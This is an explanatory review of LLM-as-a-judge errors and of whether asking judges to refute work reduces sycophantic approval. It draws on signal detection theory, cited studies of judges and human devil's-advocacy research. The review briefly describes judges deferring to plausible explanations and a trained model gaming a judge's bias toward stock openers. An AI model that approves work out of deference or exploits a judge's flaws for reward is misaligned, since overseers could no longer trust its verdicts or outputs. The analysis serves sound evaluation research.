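# Asking an AI Judge to Refute Rather Than Review: Does It Reduce Sycophantic Approval?

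## How an AI judge's errors are measured

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) used to decide whether a piece of work is acceptable, or how good it is. The work may be an answer to a maths problem, a change to a program, or a record of what another AI system did on a computer. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the term broadly, to include scores, labels, rankings and written rationales.

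Many of these judges approve incorrect work. Developers have tried to correct this by changing the judge's task, the information it receives and what happens in uncertain cases. These changes usually make the judge reject more work, but it takes some care to measure whether they also make it better at distinguishing correct work from incorrect work.

AI judges were first used for grading, which they do much faster than people. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) spent an estimated 200 person-hours labelling by hand the feedback that five language models had written on 366 faulty student programs, a job an AI judge does in minutes.

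Companies also use AI judges to check software before release. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a release gate for language models that work on fraud and money laundering, in which a panel of AI judges scores outputs against an investigator's rubric before a new model or prompt goes live. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), an AI judge reviewed 40 cases that had passed a gate's structural checks and rejected 9 for content faults such as invented feature names. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes AI agents that comment on nearly every code change inside the company, though a human still approves the changes.

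The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. When no answer key or unit test can settle whether an attempt succeeded, a judge's verdict can supply the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether a response meets each criterion of a rubric, and a weighted sum of those decisions becomes the reward. The judge's mistakes then misreport quality, and the model can also learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a case in which the judge wrongly favored stock openers, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

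### Two kinds of error and a base rate

When the verdict is a plain yes or no, a judge can be wrong in two ways.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Work is correct | Correct acceptance (share H) | False rejection (share 1 − H) |
| Work is wrong | False acceptance (share F) | Correct rejection (share 1 − F) |

Each row adds up to 100%. H is the share of correct work that the judge accepts, and F is the share of wrong work that it accepts. Neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of the judged work that is wrong.

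Accuracy, the figure most often quoted for a judge, combines all of these. With a base rate b, accuracy equals (1 − b) × H + b × (1 − F), so when b is small, F barely affects it. Jain and colleagues ran into this problem because only about 7.5% of their feedback items were invalid. Most of their judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

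A low base rate also leaves few items on which to measure F. In a test set of 200 items with a base rate of 7.5%, only 15 are wrong, so changing the verdict on one of them moves F by almost seven percentage points.

For these reasons, the more careful studies report the two rows separately. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, plots each judge by the share of successes and the share of failures it recognises. Most of the judges are lenient, which a single accuracy figure per judge would not have shown.

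Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" to mean a false acceptance, in which a judge or other checker rewarded an incorrect response. *SLMJury* (2026) and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) use the term the same way. Their "false negative" is correct work that the judge rejected, for instance because the judge invented a requirement.

People who hunt for bugs use "false positive" differently, to mean a reported bug that does not exist. Anthropic, for example, writes that its agents verify bugs "to filter out false positives". If the code is the work being judged, rejecting it because of such a report is a false rejection. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) also calls a non-existent defect a false positive, but its reviewers judge the bug reports themselves, so approving a bogus report is a false acceptance. Jain and colleagues use the term in two ways. Their "false positive validation"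 is invalid feedback that a judge approved, but their table of human labels marks invalid feedback "FP" whether or not a judge approved it. Readers can avoid confusion by first identifying what is being judged and then checking whether the judge accepted it.

### Deference and failure to see

A false acceptance alone does not show whether the judge missed the error or could have caught it but went along with someone who seemed to think the work was fine. Over-approval is the tendency to accept wrong work for any reason. Sycophantic approval is the part of over-approval that comes from deference to a person, an author or a stated opinion.

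Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, make nearly the same distinction between "judgment error" and "judgment bias", and criticize earlier benchmarks for blurring it. A judge makes a judgment error when it misjudges the quality of an answer, for example by preferring "7" as the square root of 36. It shows a bias when something irrelevant to the task influences its judgment, as when it prefers "You are absolutely correct" after a user has claimed that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. To isolate the bias, Zhou and colleagues count only cases that the judge got right before they added the irrelevant cue.

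Evaluators can test for sycophantic approval by showing the judge a piece of wrong work alone, then again with the author's name or a confident opinion attached. If the judge rejects the work alone but accepts it with the name or opinion, deference is a good explanation. If it accepts both versions, it probably missed the error, and removing the name or opinion will not help.

Deference is harder to distinguish from ignorance when a judge yields to an author on a point it was never sure of. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice question up to 100 times to see how settled their answers were, then suggested a different, wrong option. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, accepted the suggestion 7% of the time when its earlier answers had all agreed and 77% of the time when they had not. Guo and colleagues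 call only the first case "pure sycophancy" and argue that the usual measures overstate sycophancy because they pool the two.

A model can also defer to a claim when it has no one to please. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that four leading models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling them that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models give unsupported assertions too much weight as evidence. If AI judges behave the same way, an author's note that "all tests pass" could sway a judge with no user to please.

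Judges can also over-approve without deferring in this sense. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question and a candidate answer, with or without a short explanation supporting the answer. Nobody in the prompt pressed an opinion. Yet the judges accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers that they themselves had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, once a plausible one was added.

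A low sycophancy score can also mislead. The standard score is the rate at which a model changes its answer under pushback. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) points out that this counts corrected mistakes together with abandoned right answers. Shapira and colleagues found that a model can also score low because it rarely changes its answer for anyone. In their comparison, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus's lower rate was in large part a general reluctance to change its answer, since it adopted the same suggestion only 27% of the time when a credible source made it, against 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct.

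### The three measures

Developers who want a less agreeable judge mostly use three techniques. Refutation framing tells the judge to try to show that the work is wrong, ideally with a concrete counterexample, whereas the usual review framing tells it to assess the work and say whether it is acceptable. Context isolation keeps the judge from seeing the conversation, authorship, reasoning or earlier verdicts behind the work. Fail-on-uncertainty treats doubt, missing evidence or a missing verdict as a rejection.

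In practice, requests for criticism tend to be combined with other changes to the review. Course slides from UT Austin recommend a reviewer that starts fresh from the finished work, runs on a different model and is asked for findings, not praise. The practitioner's essay *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You* (2026) combines a demand for counterexamples with an independent check of every objection. If a required test cannot run, it recommends holding back the release and recording the question as unresolved, not as a proven fault.

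Agarwal's pipeline for finding security bugs is the most elaborate of these bundles. Some reviewers are told to reject each candidate report, some see only the bare claim, and a report that survives normally needs an empirical test before it goes further. The pipeline rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates, but Agarwal did not remove the parts one at a time, so we can't tell which of them caused the rejections. A high rejection rate is also easy to get, because a checker could block everything. The essay's own exercise includes a control case that such a checker fails, because it must also let clean records pass.

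### Skill and strictness

Signal detection theory separates a judge's skill from its strictness. It assumes that each piece of work gives the judge an impression of quality. Correct work gives a better impression on average than incorrect work, but impressions vary, so the two groups overlap. The judge accepts any work whose impression is above a cut-off. Its skill depends on how far apart the two groups are, and its strictness depends on where the cut-off is.

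The formulas recover both from H and F:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of a normal distribution lies. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first quantity, d' (read "d prime"), is discriminability, the distance between the two groups of impressions. A judge that accepts correct and wrong work equally often has a d' of zero, however strict it is. The second, c, is the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the groups. A negative c means the judge is lenient, and higher values mean it is stricter.

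A judge that accepts 95% of correct work and 40% of wrong work has a d' of about 1.90 and a c of about −0.70, since z(95%) is 1.645 and z(40%) is −0.253. The d' value indicates some skill at telling correct work from wrong, and the negative c indicates a strong lean towards yes.

Now a developer rewrites the prompt, and F drops from 40% to 17%. There are two quite different ways for this to happen.

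In the first case, the prompt only raises the threshold, from −0.70 to 0. Because d' stays at 1.90, z(H) is 0.95 and z(F) is −0.95. H is then about 83% and F about 17%, so false rejections rise from 5% to about 17%. In the second case, F falls to 17% but H stays at 95%, so d' rises to about 2.6 and the judge has become better at its job.

| | H | F | False rejections | d' | c | Mistakes per 1,000, base rate 10% | Mistakes per 1,000, base rate 50% |
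|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 95% | 40% | 5% | 1.90 | −0.70 | 85 | 225 |
| Threshold raised | 83% | 17% | 17% | 1.90 | 0 | 171 | 171 |
| Discriminability raised | 95% | 17% | 5% | 2.60 | −0.35 | 62 | 110 |

False acceptance falls in both cases, so a study that tests its new prompt only on wrong work will report the same improvement for both. Measuring accuracy does not solve this problem, because the result depends on how much of the work is wrong. In the last two columns, the purely stricter judge makes twice as many mistakes as the original when a tenth of the work is wrong, but fewer when half of it is.

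Strictness can still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. In training, a stricter judge can be better even if it is no better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi explain that when a checker's errors depend only on whether the response is correct, they scale the learning signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which equals H − F. In the example, changing only the threshold raises H − F from 0.55 to about 0.66, so H − F is useful but should not be treated as a measure of the judge's skill.

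Real judges do shift their threshold with little change in skill. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, plain explanations reduced the share of wrong answers that judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7% on average, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. The threshold fell by 0.39, while d' showed no clear change. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more correct answers offset most of the loss from accepting more wrong ones.

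Instructions can have a similar effect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on a mix of safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. With other factors set aside, the kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in the threshold and 8% of the variation in d'. Refusing a request is a different task from judging work, so this is only a reason to be suspicious of refutation prompts. The paper also counts refusal as a "yes", so a lower c there means a model is more willing to refuse, whereas for a judge of work it means the judge is more willing to accept.

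The formulas assume that the judge's impressions of correct and wrong work follow bell curves of equal spread. If the spreads differ, d' can change even when only the judge's threshold has moved, so small changes in d' are not very reliable. Also, z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so d' can't be calculated without a correction for a judge that never rejects anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth use the standard correction, which adds half a case to each count before calculating the percentages. If the test has only a few wrong items, this can change d' noticeably.

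## How often AI judges approve wrong work, and why

Jain and colleagues measured over-approval on a task that has no answer key. They used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models wrote comments telling the students what was wrong and how to fix it, then judged all the comments, including their own. Human annotators labeled the comments from six of the models, nearly 6,000 in total, and marked 453 as invalid. About four-fifths of these made an incorrect suggestion, and the rest referred to code that was not in the student's program.

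Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones, so a developer who relies on them to compare models will usually overrate the models. The judges also disagreed with one another. Human labelers found 92.8% of the comments from Qwen Coder Plus valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The lowest estimate was the furthest off, so at least one judge rejected far too much of that model's work.

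Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the fourteen judges, but it was no better than a more lenient judge would be at telling valid comments from invalid ones. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, and accepted 83.8% of the valid ones, fewer than any other. Its d' is 0.99 + 0.09, or about 1.07 after rounding, and its c is about −0.45. A hypothetical, more lenient judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones has an F of 75%, which gives a d' of 1.75 − 0.67, or about 1.08, and a c of about −1.21. Because so few of the comments were invalid, Gemini's strictness lowered its accuracy to about 82%, against 91% for the lenient judge. The comparison is approximate, since 96% and 25% are limits that most of the judges passed and not the scores of any one of them.

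*SLMJury* found a similar bias toward approval in a task that should be easier, because the judges were given the correct answer. Its 16 judges were small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, that judged solutions to problems in maths, science and general reasoning. The best three (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) were right about 89% of the time when they had to answer in a word or so, and 60 to 65% of their errors were approvals of wrong solutions.

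That share understates the judges' lean toward approval if most of the solutions were correct, because the judges then had fewer chances to accept a wrong solution than to reject a correct one. For example, if a fifth of the solutions were wrong, the judges would have accepted about a third of the wrong ones and rejected only about 5% of the correct ones.

### Judges of late 2026

The judges that Jain and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured newer judges in a comparable way. Three judges assessed whether patches were good, using 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to fix a real reported fault in a software project and success is determined by the project's tests. The median false acceptance rate across the submissions was 65.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 66.0% for GPT-5 mini and 40.0%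 for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol also rejected the most correct patches, 22.2%, against 9.6% and 13.1% for the other two.

AI judges accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. This held even when Li compared failed patches for the same task. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent showed the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Better agents may make subtler mistakes. An error rate that a developer measured on last year's agent could be too low for this year's.

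Cuadron and Gupta (2026) got a bleaker result in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark gives coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier code, and checks every step with hidden tests. In a separate experiment, models reviewed finished implementations without knowing who had written them, and were right 53% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of them, but it also rejected 58.4% of the correct ones.

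The table puts these judges on the same scale. The tasks differ, so it can't rank the models.

| Judge and task | Accepts correct work (H) | Accepts wrong work (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative judge, comments on student programs | 96% | 75% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, comments on student programs | 83.8% | 46.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, software patches | 90.4% | 65.7% | 0.90 | −0.85 |
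| GPT-5 mini, software patches | 86.9% | 66.0% | 0.71 | −0.77 |
| GPT-6 Sol, software patches | 77.8% | 40.0% | 1.02 | −0.26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, finished implementations | 41.6% | 40.4% | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Among the three judges of software patches, GPT-6 Sol had a slightly higher d' than Gemini 3.5 Flash and a much higher threshold for approval, so most of its advantage in catching bad patches came from strictness. GPT-6 Astra leaned towards rejection, but its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the code worked.

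Judges also err in both directions on other tasks. In *UDHRBench* (2026), four judges looked for human-rights violations in language models' responses. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly reported, and Fanar's ratio reached about twenty to one. ChatGPT wrongly reported more than it missed. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared five models with human graders on two computer-science exams. With a neutral prompt, all five marked one exam too harshly. On the other, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 were again too harsh, but the remaining three were too generous.

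Over-approval is thus common without being universal, and the same model can lean in different directions on different work.

### Missing knowledge

The simplest reason for a judge to approve a wrong answer is that it doesn't know the right one, and the image-question experiment by Cai and colleagues fits this explanation. On the main set of questions, the judges answered only 52% correctly themselves and rejected only 42% of the wrong answers, even when no explanation came with them. On a second, easier set, they answered 93% correctly and rejected 84% of the wrong answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experimenters had a model deliberately write the wrong answers for the second set, which may have made them easier to spot.

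AI judges are much more accurate when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models judge 600 answers to very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models could see the correct answers, and their verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is probably too high, though. When at least 90% of the judging set-ups agreed on a verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated that verdict as the truth, so a mistake shared by nearly all the judges would have counted as correct.

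Ignorance can't fully explain why judges approve wrong answers, because they also do so on questions they can answer themselves. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks. Each judge answered a question itself and separately judged another model's answer to it. Knowing the answer seemed to make a large difference. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 out of 100 as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the rest.

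Most of that gap was misleading. When a judge knows the answer to a question, the other model usually does too, so "correct" is usually the right verdict. Each of the eleven judges also said "correct" too often, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points across the tasks. As a result, they scored high on the questions where most answers were right and low elsewhere.

Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering well and judging well after controlling for whether the judged answer was right, with a correlation below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. Even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% on MMLU Pro questions that the judge had answered correctly and the judged model had answered incorrectly. These judges evidently failed to apply knowledge that would have let them reject more of the wrong answers.

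Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. This strengthened the correlation by about 0.35 on average, so a model that was good at answering became a more dependable judge. But a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct answer because the two don't match. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging once the judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly, though Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

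### A plausible explanation

A judge can also approve a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation even when it can answer the question correctly itself. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the judges answered 93% of the easier questions correctly, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected on those questions from 84% to 77%. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of these questions correctly, yet its rejection rate fell by about 7 percentage points.

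Plain explanations lowered the judges' threshold on the main set by 0.39 on average, and two control conditions help to explain why. Generic text that looked like an explanation but supported no particular answer raised the threshold slightly, by 0.08. An explanation borrowed from a different question raised it by 0.95. The judges were therefore responding to the explanation's support for the answer rather than to extra text alone.

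On average, persuasive rhetoric misled judges no more than a plain explanation did. Across 41 techniques, including threats, flattery and appeals to authority, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by an average of 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 points for a plain explanation. Visual support did have an effect in a further test about objects in pictures. Judges rejected 73% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. When the experimenters also drew a red box around the object named in the wrong answer, the rate fell to 50.3%, even though the box only showed where the object was and gave no evidence that the answer was correct.

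Not every judge is susceptible. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly reacted to the content of the explanations on the main set, and GPT-5.6 Luna was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when given an explanation.

*SLMJury* describes a related failure in judges that already have the correct answer. On one maths test, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96% of solutions correctly when it gave a quick verdict, but only 85.5% when it reasoned at length first. In these failures, the judge tends to follow the student's plausible steps to the wrong conclusion. *SLMJury* calls this "reasoning sycophancy", although there is no person or stated opinion to defer to. But on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, longer reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

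The effect also depends on the kind of text. Li randomly showed or hid the coding agent's closing message about its own patch and found that, on average, the message made no difference to how often judges accepted wrong patches.

### Training that rewards agreement

A third explanation is that training makes models agreeable. Developers tune language models partly on people's ratings, and raters tend to like answers that agree with them. A model that learned to agree with its users might also agree too readily when it judges. This would explain why all the judges in *Do Before You Judge* marked answers correct too often.

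There is much less evidence for it than for the other two causes. None of the measurements above compares a judge before and after such training. Li cites a finding by Wen and colleagues (2025) that training with human feedback can make human evaluators accept more wrong outputs from the trained model. That finding concerns how convincing the model's work becomes, so it might help explain why judges accept more failed patches from more capable agents, but it doesn't show that the trained model becomes a more lenient judge.

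Differences between models are also evidence against a simple version of this explanation, in which training on human ratings always makes judges lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff looked separately at 124 answers on which nearly all the judging set-ups agreed. On these, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Gemini's leniency may have a separate cause, because another Gemini model wrote the answers.

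Training probably shapes how strict a judge is by default, since the choice of model had more effect than the prompt or the amount of reasoning on whether a judge's errors were wrong approvals or wrong rejections. But the claim that training rewards agreement is too general to predict which error a given judge will tend to make.

### What a new instruction could change

An instruction can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. If a judge can't tell whether a chemical formula is right, asking it to look harder for errors may make it reject more formulas, but it has no good basis for choosing which ones. It needs a reference answer, a test it can run or a more capable model.

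Instructions are more likely to help when the judge has the relevant knowledge but isn't using it. Requiring the judge to work out its own answer or find a specific counterexample keeps it from just reading along and agreeing. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this can help a judge that is good at the task but hurt one that isn't.

An instruction in the prompt might also counter the effect of a plausible explanation. Cai and colleagues tested five such prompt changes on ten judges. The best two told the judge to decide conservatively or to answer the question before judging, and they increased the rejection of wrong answers by a relative 25% and 13%, respectively, compared with explanations alone. Both also kept the acceptance of correct answers higher than it was without any explanation. But explanations alone had already raised that acceptance, so it is hard to tell how much of the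 improvement came from skill and how much from strictness. Results also varied widely between judges, with the conservative instruction raising the rejection rate of Gemma 3-12B by 22.7 points and lowering that of InternVL3.5-8B by one.

A judge's general tendency to accept or reject answers is the easiest thing to change with an instruction. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that 81.3% of errors were false acceptances when the judge had a minimal prompt. With a long prompt containing detailed rules, a reasoning procedure and more examples, the share fell to 52.4%. Accuracy barely changed, so the longer prompt mostly shifted the judge's threshold for accepting an answer. For example, a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 mistakes on 600 answers. The longer prompt would change these from roughly 17 false acceptances and 4 false rejections to 11 and 10.

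Weaker judges can overreact to instructions to be strict or lenient. In *SLMJury*, telling Phi-4-mini to be strict cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it began to reject correct solutions. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient also hurt its accuracy, because it approved more wrong solutions. Neither instruction had much effect on Qwen3-14B when it gave quick verdicts.

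A strict instruction also made the exam graders in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* overshoot, increasing their average error in all nine comparisons. Some graders were already too harsh, but the generous ones did not improve either. On one exam, GPT-5.5 went from giving 1.23 points too many on average to giving 1.38 too few.

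## Experiments on devil's advocacy in management groups

Management researchers have spent decades testing ways to stop people from approving bad plans, concentrating on two procedures. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a proposal without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, the group weighs a plan against a counterplan built on opposite assumptions. Devil's advocacy is the nearest human equivalent of refutation framing, so its record gives some idea of what to expect from an AI judge told to object.

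### Where the procedures came from

Mason (1969) introduced dialectical inquiry to management research in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*. Mason thought that a good planning method should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones, and that existing methods often did neither. Mason's alternative drew on the philosopher Hegel's scheme, in which the conflict between a thesis and its antithesis produces a synthesis.

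*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes Mason's trial of the method at RMK Abrasives. The top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views of how to run the company, and they had to decide before they could test their assumptions. Mason presented both positions, then went through the company's ordinary operating figures and showed that every figure could support either plan. The executives had thought they were arguing about the data, but their disagreement was really about assumptions. After the debate they drew up a new plan. This is decent evidence that the method can bring assumptions to light, but without a comparison group it can't show that the new plan was better than the one they would have made anyway.

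Devil's advocacy also has a better-known champion, the psychologist Irving Janis, who made the term "groupthink" famous. William H. Whyte had coined it in *Fortune* magazine in 1952, and Janis built a theory around it from 1971. He used it for close-knit groups whose members care so much about agreeing that they stop examining the decision in front of them. One of his suggested remedies was to give a member the job of devil's advocate at each meeting. In the terms used for AI judges, groupthink is closer to deference than to a failure to see the error, because some members have doubts and keep quiet.

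The idea became very popular. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) found more than 700 citations of Janis's work between January 1989 and June 1992, along with regular articles advising managers, lawyers and doctors on how to avoid groupthink. They criticized both the theory and the research behind it. The case for appointing a critic therefore has to rest on direct tests of the procedure, not on how often people recommend it.

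### What the participants do

Experimenters usually compare the two conflict procedures with less confrontational ones. In the expert approach, participants receive one recommended plan, without criticism, and then make their decision. In the consensus approach, a group discusses the problem until its members agree on a recommendation. Some experiments also have a control group that receives no advice.

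Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, calls the two versions of the conflict procedures passive and active. In the passive version, participants do not debate. Those in the devil's advocacy condition read the expert's plan and then a written critique of it, while those in the dialectical inquiry condition read the plan and then a counterplan. Participants in both conditions then make their own decisions, often alone.

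In the active version, a group divides in two. The first half writes down its recommendations and the assumptions that support them. Under dialectical inquiry, the second half builds a counterplan on the opposite assumptions, and the two halves debate until they agree on a joint plan. Under devil's advocacy, the second half only criticizes the first half's plan. The first half revises it in response, and the exchange continues until both halves accept the result.

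When a developer tells an AI judge to refute a piece of work, the judge usually writes the critique and also gives the verdict, with no one to answer back. This differs somewhat from both versions of devil's advocacy. In the passive version, the person who decides reads someone else's critique. In the active version, the critics help make the decision, but so do the people they criticise.

### Predictions and profits

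Richard Cosier, a management researcher, was sceptical of the early enthusiasm for dialectical inquiry. Field studies had found that managers liked it, but this didn't show that it improved their plans. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin therefore measured performance directly in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978).

In their first experiment, which Simko describes, 84 MBA students made a series of predictions with help from advisers who contradicted each other on some trials and more or less agreed on others. The students thought the conflicting advice was more helpful, but it did not make their predictions significantly more accurate, so their opinions alone were not good evidence that conflict works.

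In the second experiment, a business game, each of 108 undergraduates ran a small shop that sold two products, and chose the prices, product mix, advertising and promotions in each of eight rounds. The experimenters had set up three different markets without telling the students. After the second round, some students received a plan and a critique, some a plan and a counterplan, some a plan alone and some nothing. Students with the critique made more profit than those with the counterplan or the plan alone in all three markets, but in only two markets did they make more than the students who received nothing.

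Schwenk and Cosier (1980), in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, gave 96 undergraduates a financial version of the prediction task, in which they predicted a company's price/earnings ratio from measures of its liquidity, inventory turnover and debt relative to equity. Schwenk and Cosier suggested that a critique might be more useful than a counterplan because people with two opposing plans are tempted to pick one, even if both are wrong. If they have only a plan and a list of its weaknesses, they have no ready-made alternative and may go back to the evidence.

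A further experiment by Schwenk in 1982 fits this explanation. It added a condition in which students received both the critique and the counterplan. Students who received the critique, with or without the counterplan, did better than those who received only the counterplan or the unchallenged plan, which suggests that the critique caused the improvement. Chanin and Shapiro, who defended dialectical inquiry, replied that it had always included criticism when done properly, so Schwenk had only restored what the earlier experiments had left out.

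The advantage of the critique over the counterplan was not very stable. Cosier (1980) varied the difficulty of the goal and the context of the decision, and found no significant overall difference between the two procedures, though the order in which people met the contexts did matter. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs of a similar effect from the order of presentation, and argued that it cast serious doubt on how earlier studies had implemented both procedures. If readers give extra weight to whatever they read last, a critique that always follows the plan will look more persuasive than it is.

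Dialectical inquiry also did poorly in a mail experiment with professional planners. Cosier and Aplin sent a case and a committee report to planners at the United Way of America, a charity, and asked them to write a plan. Judges gave consistently low ratings to plans by those who had received the counterplan, and complained that these plans took too few risks. Simko objects that each planner worked alone and so missed the debate that is supposed to make the method work. This is a fair objection to the experiment as a test of dialectical inquiry, but it matters less for comparisons with AI judges, which also tend to read a document and decide alone.

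### Groups that argue

In the best-known experiment with real argument, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students analyse a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Management teachers and researchers then rated each group's final recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy, as one might expect, since Mason designed dialectical inquiry to improve assumptions.

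Members of the consensus groups, though, were more satisfied, more willing to accept the group's decision and more eager to keep working together. Losing this goodwill hurts a company, which needs the same people to carry out the plan and meet again, but it matters much less for an AI judge.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, examined why conflict helped by comparing the quality of each group's work with that of its members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict procedure did significantly better than their average member, but the consensus groups did not. According to Simko, the conflict groups outperformed even their best member. The consensus groups therefore seem to have had useful knowledge that they failed to use, much like the AI judges that approve a wrong answer to a question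 they can answer themselves.

Some of the benefit might come from having definite steps to follow rather than from criticism. The conflict groups had a more elaborate procedure, with separate subgroups and explicit lists of assumptions, and Fjermestad notes that groups seeking consensus without a particular procedure often do worse than groups that follow one. A comparison with consensus groups therefore can't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of procedure.

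Students are also a convenient sample rather than an ideal one. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the same three procedures among middle managers who were rising quickly in their company and whose work included strategic planning. They followed the groups over time to study the effect of practice. Fjermestad cites this experiment and the 1986 one as evidence that both conflict procedures improve the decisions of teams that meet in person.

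Business games gave a different ranking. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments, one with final-year business students and one with experienced managers, in which teams ran a simulated company. Dialectical inquiry left the companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus. Its participants were also the most satisfied, the reverse of the 1986 result. Simko used a similar game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, and found that dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus. A variant in which each half of the group had to argue for the other half's recommendations also outperformed consensus, and caused noticeably less friction.

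The setting also matters. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) describes a longer experiment with groups that communicated only by computer, in which dialectical inquiry led to no better decisions than consensus. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared face-to-face groups with groups linked by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem, and chose a better one, than groups that used dialectical inquiry or had only an expert's plan. The groups linked by computer considered more solutions than the face-to-face groups but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

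### Which procedure comes out ahead

Charles Schwenk tried to settle whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better by using meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989) found neither procedure superior. A broader meta-analysis in 1990 again found that neither was clearly better, but devil's advocacy generally outperformed the expert approach. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in a review of conflict in teams, summarise Schwenk's result as showing that people exposed to a devil's advocate make better judgments than people who are not.

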